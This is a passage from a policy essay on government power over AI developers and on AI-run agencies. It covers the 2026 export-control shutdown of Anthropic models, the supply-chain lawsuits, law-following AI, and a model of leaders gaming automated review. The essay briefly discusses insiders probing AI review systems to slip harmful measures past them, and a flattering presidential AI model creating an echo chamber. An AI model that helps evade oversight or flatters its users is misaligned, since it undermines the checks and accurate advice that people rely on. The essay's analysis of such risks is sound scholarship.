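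At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter, which required the company "until further notice" to get an individual licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. This covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* adds that Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. The law firm Spencer Fane reports in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut down both models worldwide.

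The Commerce Department calls this kind of order an "is informed" letter because it informs one company that it now needs a licence. The department does not publish these letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but a letter covering all foreigners was new.

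Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the department's export regulations lets the department require a licence when goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in some countries, including China and Russia. Neither provision requires the president to declare an emergency.

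The legal dispute is over whether someone who asks a model a question and reads the answer has received an export. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), before the letter became public, that the government had at least a plausible case. A model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are clearly a technology, so the government could restrict foreign employees' access to them. Some answers might also count as technology if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. The government could add that rivals can copy much of a model's ability by asking it millions of questions and training their own model on the replies. Anthropic has complained of foreign developers doing this.

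Bloomberg's publication of the letter on 16 June weakened the argument about the models' answers, because Lutnick had restricted the models themselves and had not identified any controlled item that their answers would help someone make. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares a user of Fable to someone who runs a program without seeing its source code. The regulations treat showing source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but they exempt the machine-readable version of the program, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By that logic, not every conversation with a model is an export just because someone could copy the model by asking it questions.

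Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The bill the House passed in January 2026 to let the department control remote access would have been pointless if the department already had that power. The regulation's focus on military intelligence in a few countries is also hard to reconcile with an order that shut out Canadians.

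These objections are strong against a worldwide ban on ordinary use but much weaker against controls on the weights. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but even a real danger would not by itself make a conversation an "export" in the legal sense.

Few people outside the Commerce Department had a chance to raise these points before the letter went out. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export office, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but the Commerce Department does not need their approval to send a letter imposing a licence requirement. Kessler said the government had assessed the risk itself, and pointed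 to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" when asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House.

The courts offered limited help because the 2018 Act exempts most export control decisions from the law under which people usually challenge federal agencies. A company therefore generally cannot argue that a decision was arbitrary or poorly explained. It can argue that an official violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the statute, but both are harder to prove. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded the statute.

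The government and Anthropic then settled the matter between themselves. On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos again. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he announced that the controls "are withdrawn" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and the government's testers agreed that the new safeguards were very strong. The company also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on standards for future models. Spencer Fane notes that the exact terms are secret, and that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

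Without published criteria, nobody outside the negotiation can tell whether the shutdown prevented an attack or only interrupted many people's work. A defender of the letter could reasonably call the shutdown a success, because the government acted within days of learning of a danger, the company improved its safeguards, and the restriction ended in less than three weeks. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter saying the government had overstated the threat, and Anthropic found in tests that less capable models could reproduce the results.

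Measured by the five conditions, the shutdown was easy to undo in law and in practice, because the models ran on Anthropic's own servers. Its visibility depended on Anthropic's announcement and a leak, and there was limited opportunity to contest the order. Voters and legislators played no part in reversing it. The letter also pressures other developers to join the government's voluntary reviews. Kessler told the committee that developers now know his office has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out.

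### Two supply chain designations

On the afternoon of 27 February, shortly before Anthropic's deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced a little over an hour later that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk" and that no military contractor could do any business with it. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two statutes. Both let the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might let someone sabotage or manipulate its systems, and neither requires a declared emergency. Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

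| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Interim decision | Injunction against the government, March 2026 | Request to suspend the designation refused, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful, 25 September, by 2–1 |
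| Position afterwards | Ruling still in effect in late September | Request for rehearing pending in November |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued an injunction that stopped agencies from enforcing the measures while the case continued. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk and that Hegseth's decision was arbitrary.

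Her ruling drew on unusually detailed evidence. The Pentagon had justified the designation in a four-page memorandum, warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the company had shown, without contradiction, that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it. A changed model would need new testing. The restrictions on use existed only in the contract, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret clearance while they were in force. On 4 March, a day after the designation, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought this inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

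The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more willing to defer to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges also acknowledged that the case raised new and difficult questions, and asked whether Anthropic could alter its models after delivery, the law firm Jones Walker noted.

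In September, two of the three judges upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly restricted model might shut down and make a military operation fail, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority read "manipulate" in the statute to mean arranging or controlling something skilfully, so a company could be a risk because of what it did, whatever its reasons. For the majority, it was enough that Anthropic openly limited how the Pentagon could use Claude. The judges also rejected the free speech and due process claims.

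Judge Karen Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she thought Congress had aimed the law at hostile people who secretly tamper with products, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief for Anthropic, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the Pentagon could now treat other companies' ordinary licence terms as threats.

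The difference in wording explains part of the split. Anthropic is certainly a "person" in the legal sense, but it is hard to describe as an adversary. The courts also took different views of the same facts. Lin checked whether the feared sabotage was possible, while the D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the Pentagon's judgment of the danger. This deference removed much of the value of being able to sue.

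The government has a respectable argument that goes beyond either statute. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a group close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the military needs certainty about the lawful uses of software its missions depend on. An elected government should also decide how the armed forces fight, and many voters would dislike a software company vetoing those decisions. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but she objected to forcing unrelated businesses to choose between Anthropic and the military, and to cutting Anthropic off from the rest of the government.

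On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. That court has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018, and Morse (2026) expects it to rehear this one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of the purchases covered by the second designation, but the president's government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors remain blocked.

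### The argument for a permanent emergency

Rozenshtein has also argued that AI could make emergencies permanent. Set out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The threats that AI creates will not end, because models keep improving and knowledge of how to build them spreads.
2. The law lets a president decide that a threat is an emergency and renew that decision alone.
3. Congress and the courts will rarely overrule him.
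4. AI makes quick action seem more necessary and gives the executive more ability to carry it out.

If all four hold, a president could lawfully declare an AI emergency that never reaches a natural end.

The response to terrorism shows how a lasting threat can prolong emergency powers. George W. Bush declared an emergency three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it was still in force more than twenty years later because no president wanted to announce that terrorism was over. Nobody will be able to announce that AI-assisted hacking is over either. But a lasting danger does not necessarily justify lasting emergency powers. Societies manage fires and epidemics through ordinary laws, and Congress could do the same for AI once it understood the risk.

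The legal premise is the most secure, since the National Emergencies Act works as described. The premise about Congress and the courts is mostly right about Congress, which rarely has two-thirds of its members willing to oppose a president, but it is less accurate about judges. *Learning Resources* and Lin's judgment both went against the executive during claimed threats to the nation, but only after months of harm.

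AI could plausibly speed up both emergencies and the government's response to them, but this is still poorly tested. An attack that runs at machine speed leaves little time for debate, and a government with capable AI systems could search records, pick out suspects and issue orders with few staff. Past emergencies often ended, or mattered less, because emergency measures were expensive and tedious to enforce, a limit that software might remove. In the main American cases so far, however, people have cited AI to justify a power, and there is little evidence of AI systems exercising one.

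The events of 2026 also suggest that standing powers are a more realistic danger than the emergency powers on which the argument focuses. Neither Lutnick nor Hegseth needed a declared emergency. Hegseth described his decision as final and permanent, and Lutnick's licence requirement applied "until further notice". A president who wanted lasting control over AI companies would gain little by declaring an emergency, because he would have to publish a renewal every year and Congress would have an occasion to vote. He could instead issue a series of orders under standing powers, each fairly easy to defend and none with an expiry date.

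### Faster powers or limits first

Some people think the law makes governments too slow in an AI disaster. Suppose a criminal's AI agent started spreading through hospital networks on a Saturday night, using rented computers. An official might save lives by ordering the cloud company to cut it off within the hour, but not if they had to spend Monday finding a statute first. If no law fits, the official will probably stretch an existing one to cover it. Kessler's office used export controls in June partly because they were available.

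Even Anthropic, which received the June letter, said at the time that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but under a clear and fair statutory process based on technical facts. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous models after outside testing, with protection against political favouritism. A company has reasons to prefer a process that gives it a hearing, but that doesn't make the idea wrong. A law could let officials act immediately and require them to justify the order to a judge within a few days.

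China has done more of this planning. Its national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, covers AI safety risks as well as disasters such as earthquakes and epidemics. Such a plan can settle who is in charge before a crisis begins, and American officials had no comparable plan in June. But Chinese voters cannot remove the leaders who would use the plan, and no independent court can overrule them, so China's example does not show how to keep such preparations under democratic control.

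Others, including Kevin Frazier, who writes about AI law, want Congress to set limits before it grants new powers. Legislators bargain hardest over limits before a crisis, when none of them knows who will hold the power or who will suffer from it. After a disaster, they tend to grant whatever the executive requests, and the two-thirds rule makes those powers hard to take back. But a disaster may come while Congress is still arguing about the limits. Passing the power and its limits in one statute would reduce that risk, if Congress can agree on both.

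The supply chain case shows how carefully legislators must write those limits. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticises the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary when the record of Congress's deliberations points to a narrower purpose. He may be right about the law, but if Congress wants a future power to reach only hostile actors, it should say so in the statute's definition, because judges may not look for the restriction anywhere else.

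### Whether politics restrains presidents better than law

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, would expect little from either approach. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they argue that legal limits on the modern American presidency are weak, especially in a crisis. Congress grants broad powers because it cannot foresee events, and judges lack the information and confidence to second-guess the executive. In their account, politics still restrains presidents, who want to win elections, keep their allies and persuade the public that they are acting in good faith. A president whom nobody trusts finds it hard to get anything done.

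The June letter fits this theory fairly well. Lutnick withdrew it without a court order, after negotiations with a company whose models many businesses used. Security experts were objecting in public, and the administration risked damaging confidence in an industry it wanted to promote. By the time Kessler faced hostile questions in Congress, the controls were already gone. The 2019 emergency also fits, since the law gave Congress a way to stop Trump that could not work without the votes of two-thirds of its members.

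The tariff case fits Posner and Vermeule's argument badly. Trump wanted to keep the tariffs and had the votes in Congress to block an override, but he lost because six judges read a statute against him. Posner and Vermeule could reply that he soon found another law, and that the replacement matters more than the judgment. But that law limits both the rate of the tariffs and how long they can last without a vote in Congress. Lin's judgment likewise ended the government's boycott by contractors, which six months of political pressure had not done.

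Political opposition also depends on people knowing what the government has done. Anthropic announced the letter within hours, Bloomberg soon published it, and millions of users had noticed that the models were gone. The same office could send a confidential letter to a small developer without a well-known product, and that developer might comply quietly because it could not afford a fight. Voters would not know there was anything to object to. A legal duty to publish such orders after a short delay would protect that developer better than public opinion could.

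## Government agencies run by AI systems

Public opinion and their own staff both limit presidents in practice. A president can sign an order alone, but thousands of people have to carry it out, and some will be slow, doubtful or unwilling. If AI systems did most of that work, an executive could gain a great deal of power without any change in the law.

### Why executives have needed many people

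In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that the difficulty of managing the executive branch has limited presidents more than the Constitution has. The paper recounts Harry Truman's 1952 prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would say "Do this! Do that!" as president and find that nothing happened. The American executive branch has nearly three million employees in about 400 agencies. Career officials may delay an instruction, read it narrowly or never learn what the president wanted.

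Some of this friction is only inefficiency, but some protects people. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, point out that an elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would need the army, the police and the bureaucracy to go along. Officials might refuse out of conscience, to protect their reputations, or because a later government could prosecute them.

Officials also leak. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, note that the public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. An AI system does not fear prison, and its builders will design it to keep government secrets. It could also act against thousands of people before a judge had read the first complaint, and if it worked online, its victims might be unable to prove that a government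 agency was responsible.

The 2025 article also shows how a legal remedy could disappear. A prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine as punishment for rudeness, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system ran the prison and forged the note, the prisoner would have nobody to sue in states where the government itself is immune, because the law does not treat the system as a person and the staff who withheld the medicine believed the note.

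The argument that AI-run agencies could weaken democratic control is mostly reasoning about the future. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter acknowledged in May 2026 that AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works. Human staff are an unreliable safeguard, since many officials obey unlawful orders, and those who resist may be obstructing a good policy that voters chose.

### When the government can punish every violation

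Legislatures set penalties knowing that the authorities will miss most offences. Suppose the fine for a minor traffic offence is $500 and the police catch one offender in a hundred, so that an offence costs the driver $5 on average. If cameras and software catch everyone, each offence costs $500, although nobody has amended the law.

Rozenshtein calls this "perfect enforcement" and thinks it would make punishment much harsher than Congress intended. In his main example, immigration, a president could order a single system to find every visitor who has overstayed a visa and start proceedings against all of them, leaving officers to carry out millions of instructions.

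The president would have a respectable legal argument for full enforcement. The Constitution requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and courts have let agencies ignore many violations because the agencies lack the resources to pursue them all. If software made it possible to pursue them all, he could argue that he is only doing what Congress wrote, and perhaps that he must. Full enforcement could therefore begin without a vote in Congress, while members who wanted to soften the statute might need two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Voters would keep some control, because the next president could scale back enforcement within days, but that would be too late for many people already deported.

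Defenders of full enforcement reply that discretion hides bias. A police officer who warns one driver and fines the next seldom has to explain the difference. Rozenshtein concedes that software that treats identical violations the same way could be more consistent, accurate and just than human officials. Strict enforcement might also improve the law, because people with influence would then feel the effects of bad laws as well. Ulysses Grant said in his first inaugural address that he knew no better way to get a bad law repealed than to enforce it strictly.

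That reply depends on the government enforcing all its laws this way. The government could instead use software to pursue every visa violation and leave tax evasion to a few overworked auditors. Whoever decides which laws to enforce with software would then hold the discretion.

The software may also copy the bias it was supposed to remove. Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a system trained on an industry's past promotions will learn to favour men if the industry did. She describes a similar risk in a Pennsylvania tool that helped decide which families needed attention from child welfare services. People reported Black families more often, sometimes over something as minor as a missed doctor's appointment, so those families were likely to be overrepresented in the data. Still, it is easier to test one program for bias than a thousand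 officials, provided someone outside the agency has access to the program.

### A president with an opinion on everything

Presidents have time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, and officials settle the rest. Rozenshtein expects AI to change this. Developers could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts until it could predict his view of a wetlands permit or an organic food label. Officials would have to clear their decisions with the model. White House staff would occasionally show the president a sample of its answers and correct any that he disliked.

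In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who once led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, pressed Rozenshtein on whether this could work. He asked how a model could have predicted whether Donald Trump wanted a second strike on a suspected drug boat in September 2025, when Trump's preferences are so unstable. He doubted that the government was competent to build such a system within three to five years. He also worried about losing the facts that come out when departments argue.

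Rozenshtein grants that the model would be least useful on prominent questions, where the president's advisers already know what he wants. But he argues that the model only has to follow the president's wishes more closely than a distant civil servant does, and that even a presidency 10 percent more powerful would matter. He thinks decisions on individual cases are the easiest place to start, because they make up nearly all of the executive branch's work by volume. For example, a model could score every asylum application, and the White House could adjust the passing score until almost all applicants failed or almost all passed.

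DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, expects the greater change to come from information flowing up to the president. He describes a system in which separate AI agents would draw on data from across the government, and a single model in the Oval Office would use their work to advise the president. This would demand less change from the bureaucracy, because civil servants could keep making decisions as before. But a president who relied on the model might consult fewer people who could tell him he was wrong, and DiNapoli warns that a flattering model could create an echo chamber.

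Goldsmith's hardest question was why any of this would be bad. Voters elect presidents but not civil servants, so if they choose a president who promised faster building permits, an official who quietly delays the applications is thwarting what they voted for. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned similarly when the Supreme Court let presidents dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

The electoral argument is sound where the law leaves a choice to the president, but much weaker where a statute requires an official to examine the facts of one person's case. An asylum seeker whose score fell below a cutoff set by the White House would be refused because of a quota, whatever had happened to her at home. The argument is also rather weak when a model predicts the president's opinion on a subject he has never considered, since neither he nor the voters made the choice.

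Another reply is that AI systems can leave better records than people. A minister who wants to punish a critic can telephone an official and leave no record of the order. An AI system can keep every instruction and draft, so an investigator might later find the exact instruction to reject the critic's application. DiNapoli thinks the Presidential Records Act may already cover some of a president's exchanges with a model, and suggests that Congress could fund only systems that save them. He also expects presidents to claim executive privilege over these records.

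Records help people only if they can get them. In a West Virginia case that Katyal describes, a contractor's secret formula cut Medicaid funds for a woman with severe developmental disabilities from $130,000 to $72,000, too little for her to stay in her family home. She challenged the cut in court and won. The judge objected that the contractor had not disclosed which factors the formula used or given reasons specific to her case.

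### Peterson's model of an inherited system

Good records and consistent rules can also help a leader who wants to escape democratic checks. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a government that automates its agencies in good faith and later hands them to such a leader.

AI output is uncertain, so agencies set thresholds for it, require standard forms of reasoning and keep logs. A proposed decision either passes this review or gets a warning. A new leader's staff can submit a draft, see what triggered the warning, change the wording and try again. Eventually they may find a measure that complies with every procedure but still harms democracy, such as an enforcement policy that falls mainly on the opposition's donors. In an agency staffed by people, they would have to persuade many officials to apply the rules selectively, and any of those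 officials might disclose the plan.

How exposed the system is depends on its scale and codification. Scale is the share of official decisions that pass through AI-assisted review. Codification is how standardised that review is, so that the same draft gets the same answer in every office. The two tend to rise together because human reviewers can examine only a limited number of doubtful cases, so an agency that automates more work has to settle more of those cases by fixed rules.

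Peterson considers three safeguards. The first limits how many versions of a policy political leaders can submit for review. The second separates review from operations, which makes it harder for the people running a policy to use the reviewers' feedback to perfect it. The third lets courts or other bodies reverse a harmful measure before it has much effect.

Let ρ be the chance that a single attempt is harmful and passes review, and let ψ be the chance that such a measure then lasts long enough to matter. One attempt succeeds with probability ρψ, so it fails with probability 1 − ρψ. If the leader gets M attempts at each of N decision points, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − ρψ) multiplied by itself MN times. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

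p = 1 − (1 − ρψ)^(MN)

The numbers below are only illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities in a real government.

| Situation | ρψ | M | N | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.001 | 20 | 50 | 63% |
| Strict limit on attempts | 0.001 | 2 | 50 | 10% |
| Faster remedies, which halve ψ | 0.0005 | 20 | 50 | 39% |
| Four times as many decision points | 0.001 | 20 | 200 | 98% |

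A leader who makes 1,000 attempts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, will probably succeed at least once, even though an official who approves one system may reasonably regard its risk as small. Each safeguard reduces a different term in the formula: limits reduce M, separation reduces ρ, and remedies reduce ψ.

Standardised review also deters open lawbreaking, so Peterson adds the risk of it to the hidden risk. The first rules and logs help a lot because they expose blatant abuses that nobody could prove before. Each later round of standardisation exposes fewer of these but still makes review easier for insiders to predict. Further standardisation does harm once the extra help it gives insiders outweighs the open abuse it prevents. This happens sooner when the system is large and the safeguards are weak.

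Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without standardised review, open abuse has a 50 percent chance of success and hidden abuse has none. Moderate standardisation lowers the chance for open abuse to 15 percent and raises it for hidden abuse to 20 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 50 percent to 32 percent. Complete standardisation lowers the chance for open abuse to 2 percent but raises it for hidden abuse to 40 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 41 percent.

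For this reason Peterson separates auditability from predictability. Auditability is how easily outsiders can see and challenge what an agency did. Predictability, which he calls insider-facing standardisation, is how reliably insiders can tell what will pass review and reuse a successful trick elsewhere. Reforms usually increase both, but in the model auditability only lowers the risk and predictability only raises it. An agency could therefore keep full logs for courts and auditors while preventing its political leaders from running hundreds of trial drafts through the review.

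Ordinary people need predictable rules too. A benefits office that hid its criteria to stop insiders from exploiting them would bring back secret law. It would do better to publish the criteria and restrict who can test drafts against the system.

Under the same model, a later democratic government might leave the danger in place. A budget crisis can push agencies to automate quickly, before anyone has built the safeguards. When the crisis ends, the new government finds that benefits and permits depend on the system. It repairs the faults that are cheapest to fix and stops, because rebuilding the rest would cost more than it seems worth. The law still allows a full change, but that change has become harder to make in practice. Dependence on the company that supplies the system can make it harder still.

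All this is theory without data, and several of its assumptions are strong:

- Every attempt has the same chance of success, independent of the others. A real leader would learn from failures, which would raise the risk. On the other hand, fifty offices using the same software might all reject the same trick, so fifty attempts would count for little more than one.
- A failed attempt costs nothing, although a rejected draft could alarm a reviewer who then tells a reporter.
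- One lasting measure is enough to cause democratic failure. Peterson shows that the main result survives if failure takes several.
- Standardisation leaves the legal grey area about as large as before. He accepts that if better rules shrank it fast enough, the harmful turning point could disappear.
- Safeguards stay fixed while automation grows.

Peterson makes predictions that researchers could test. For instance, after a change of government, measures that pass review despite public objections should be more common in agencies with larger and more standardised systems. Until somebody tests this, the model is useful for deciding which safeguards to consider, but it is a poor basis for estimating how likely the danger is.

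### Robodebt and SyRI

Two older schemes give better evidence of what automation does in practice, though neither used advanced AI. Australia's Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic, and the Dutch system SyRI compared government files against a list of risk indicators.

Robodebt, a scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded in 2016. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second, the software would treat her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported no income. It would then calculate a debt, and she would have to prove it wrong, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

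Staff had previously examined about 20,000 such mismatches a year, and the automated scheme at its height processed about that many in a week. The Federal Court of Australia later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

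People contested the debts early and won, but the scheme continued. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in 2017 that averaged income could not prove a debt. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the government did not appeal and kept sending demands to everyone else. It also won a national election in May 2019. That November, more than four years after the pilot began, the government conceded in a test case brought with help from Victoria Legal Aid that one woman's debt was unlawful, and the scheme's central method ended. Refunds followed in 2020.

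Robodebt is mixed evidence for the argument about human staff. The need for staff had kept the number of investigations low until automation removed that limit. But many officials knew about the scheme's problems and did not stop it. The royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that the plan did not fit the legislation.

Under rules dating from 2014, Dutch authorities used SyRI (System Risk Indication) in poorer neighbourhoods to identify people who might be committing fraud. The system combined data on matters such as work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts. Civil rights groups and two well-known writers sued in 2018, and a trade union joined them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government did not appeal.

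The harm from SyRI is harder to measure than the harm in Australia, because the court ruled on the system's secrecy and intrusion into privacy and did not count wrongful accusations. The state assured the judges that SyRI did not learn from data by itself, but they could not check this because the state had refused to disclose the risk model. They held that the law gave people too few ways to find out how the system had used their data or to defend themselves against its results.

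Courts ended both practices, but only after years of use. Newer systems might be harder to challenge and harder to stop. A lawyer could explain Robodebt's error in one sentence, and the same error ran through every case. A language model could give each claimant a different, plausible reason, which would make it harder to show that hundreds of thousands of decisions shared one unlawful method. Both governments could stop fairly easily because their agencies still had people who knew how to do the work.

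### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

If officials can protect the public by refusing illegal orders, engineers could try to build AI systems that refuse them too. In a 2025 article, O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI" agents, which would serve their users but would not carry out illegal orders or use illegal means to carry out legal ones. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) places such work in the emerging field of legal alignment, the study of whether and why AI agents should obey the law.

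They would have the law bar other agents from sensitive government jobs, much as it bars many convicted criminals from the police and the armed forces. Courts could cancel regulatory orders that came from a system without these limits. Congress could require the government to run its AI agents only on chips that reject uncertified agents. They prefer law to a company's own moral code because legislatures enact laws, while a developer's values may be only those of its staff.

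*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter et al., 2026) reports that few of the roughly forty scholars present disputed that the threat of punishment would deter government AI systems less than it deters human officials. The scholars disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain private users of AI.

Somebody must still decide which orders are legal, because most orders that matter are neither plainly legal nor plainly criminal. In 2025, an AI system collecting customs duties would have had to decide whether the president's power to "regulate" imports in an emergency allowed Trump's tariffs. Refusing to collect them would have matched the Supreme Court's eventual ruling, but software would also have overruled an elected president on a question that divided the justices.

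The 2025 article considers several ways to settle such questions. The system could use its own legal judgment, but it might reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it everywhere at once. It could predict what a court would decide, as long as it ignored the chance that someone would bribe the judge or hide the evidence. Yet many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. It could accept the president's interpretation, which normally binds the executive branch, but then the president would be setting the limits on his own power. If Congress told the system to reject his interpretation, he could argue that Congress was intruding on his constitutional authority.

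Leaving the answer to judges would create another concentration of power, since a single ruling could redirect every government system in the country. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of trial judges, chosen at random from across the country, should hear such disputes first. The panel would still need a method for interpreting statutes. The workshop's participants asked whether a system should follow a statute's words or its purpose, which engineers would have to decide before anyone used the system. They also noted that software that never breaks a rule comes close to full enforcement, which people often resent even when they approve of the rule.

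Robodebt shows that the effect of law-following AI depends heavily on whose view of the law it relies on. Government lawyers had raised doubts at the start, but officials went on treating the scheme as lawful. A law-following system would have sent out the same demands if it had relied on the department's official position, but would have stopped in 2017 if it had relied on Carney's rulings. Law-following AI would also do little to stop the measures in Peterson's model, which pass because they are not clearly illegal.

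A narrower version seems more workable. The system would refuse acts that are clearly criminal or unconstitutional, such as forging a prisoner's medical note. It would refer doubtful orders to a named official, whose decision would go on record for a court or inspector to examine. This would restore some of the protection that a stubborn civil servant gives, and it would leave disputed policy to people whom voters can remove.

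AI systems that refuse unlawful orders can serve as a safeguard only if the government is willing to buy them. In September 2026, two of three appeals judges in Washington accepted the Pentagon's view that Anthropic was a supply chain risk because it openly limited what its models would do for the military, though the company has asked for a rehearing. A developer whose model refused unlawful orders could face the same treatment if officials disagreed about what was unlawful. Congress could protect the developer by passing a law that requires models to refuse such orders, but the president, whose orders the model might refuse, could veto the bill.

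## Laws, contracts and treaties that bind later governments

A law that made AI systems refuse unlawful orders would last only until a later Congress repealed it. Many politicians look for ways to make the laws they pass harder to repeal. Lawyers use the term "entrenchment" for making a rule or arrangement harder to change than ordinary law. Formal entrenchment requires a special majority, such as two-thirds of parliament, for any change. Priced entrenchment lets an ordinary majority change the rule but makes the change expensive, for instance by requiring compensation. Practical entrenchment means the state can no longer do without the arrangement, so a vote to end it would achieve little for years.

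A rule is entrenched when a present majority wants to change it but faces an obstacle to doing so. A rule can be old without being entrenched. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, give the example of laws against murder, which survive because voters still want them.

### The rule that one legislature cannot bind the next

In Britain and the United States, a legislature cannot make its own statutes unrepealable. In 1879 the US Supreme Court let Ohio move a county seat that an earlier statute had "permanently established" in one place. The Court reasoned that each legislature has as much power to repeal a law as its predecessor had to enact it. If Congress passed a law requiring a two-thirds majority for any future AI regulation, the next Congress could presumably ignore that requirement and regulate AI by an ordinary majority. Judges have seldom had to enforce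 this rule because legislatures have rarely tried to bind their successors.

Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs, law professors at New York University and Harvard, argue that politicians can get much the same result as an unrepealable statute by other means. In an example they take from Posner and Vermeule, a legislature that wants to keep bicycles out of a park can replace the concrete paths with gravel. A later majority may lawfully allow bicycles again, but it will have to pay for new paths.

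The main example is Social Security, the American public pension. Congress could repeal it by ordinary statute, but the programme turned retired people into a powerful group that punishes politicians who threaten their benefits. Franklin Roosevelt wanted this, and boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap the programme. Politicians can also move a decision to people whom voters cannot easily influence. The Federal Reserve agreed with other central banks on how much capital banks must hold, so an American majority that wanted a different figure would have to overcome both an insulated institution and an international agreement.

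Levinson and Sachs also warn that a sunset clause may not prevent entrenchment. Congress passed George W. Bush's tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 with an expiry date in 2010. The people who gained from the cuts had a strong reason to fight for an extension, and Congress later made most of the cuts permanent. A temporary tax break for data centres could become entrenched the same way.

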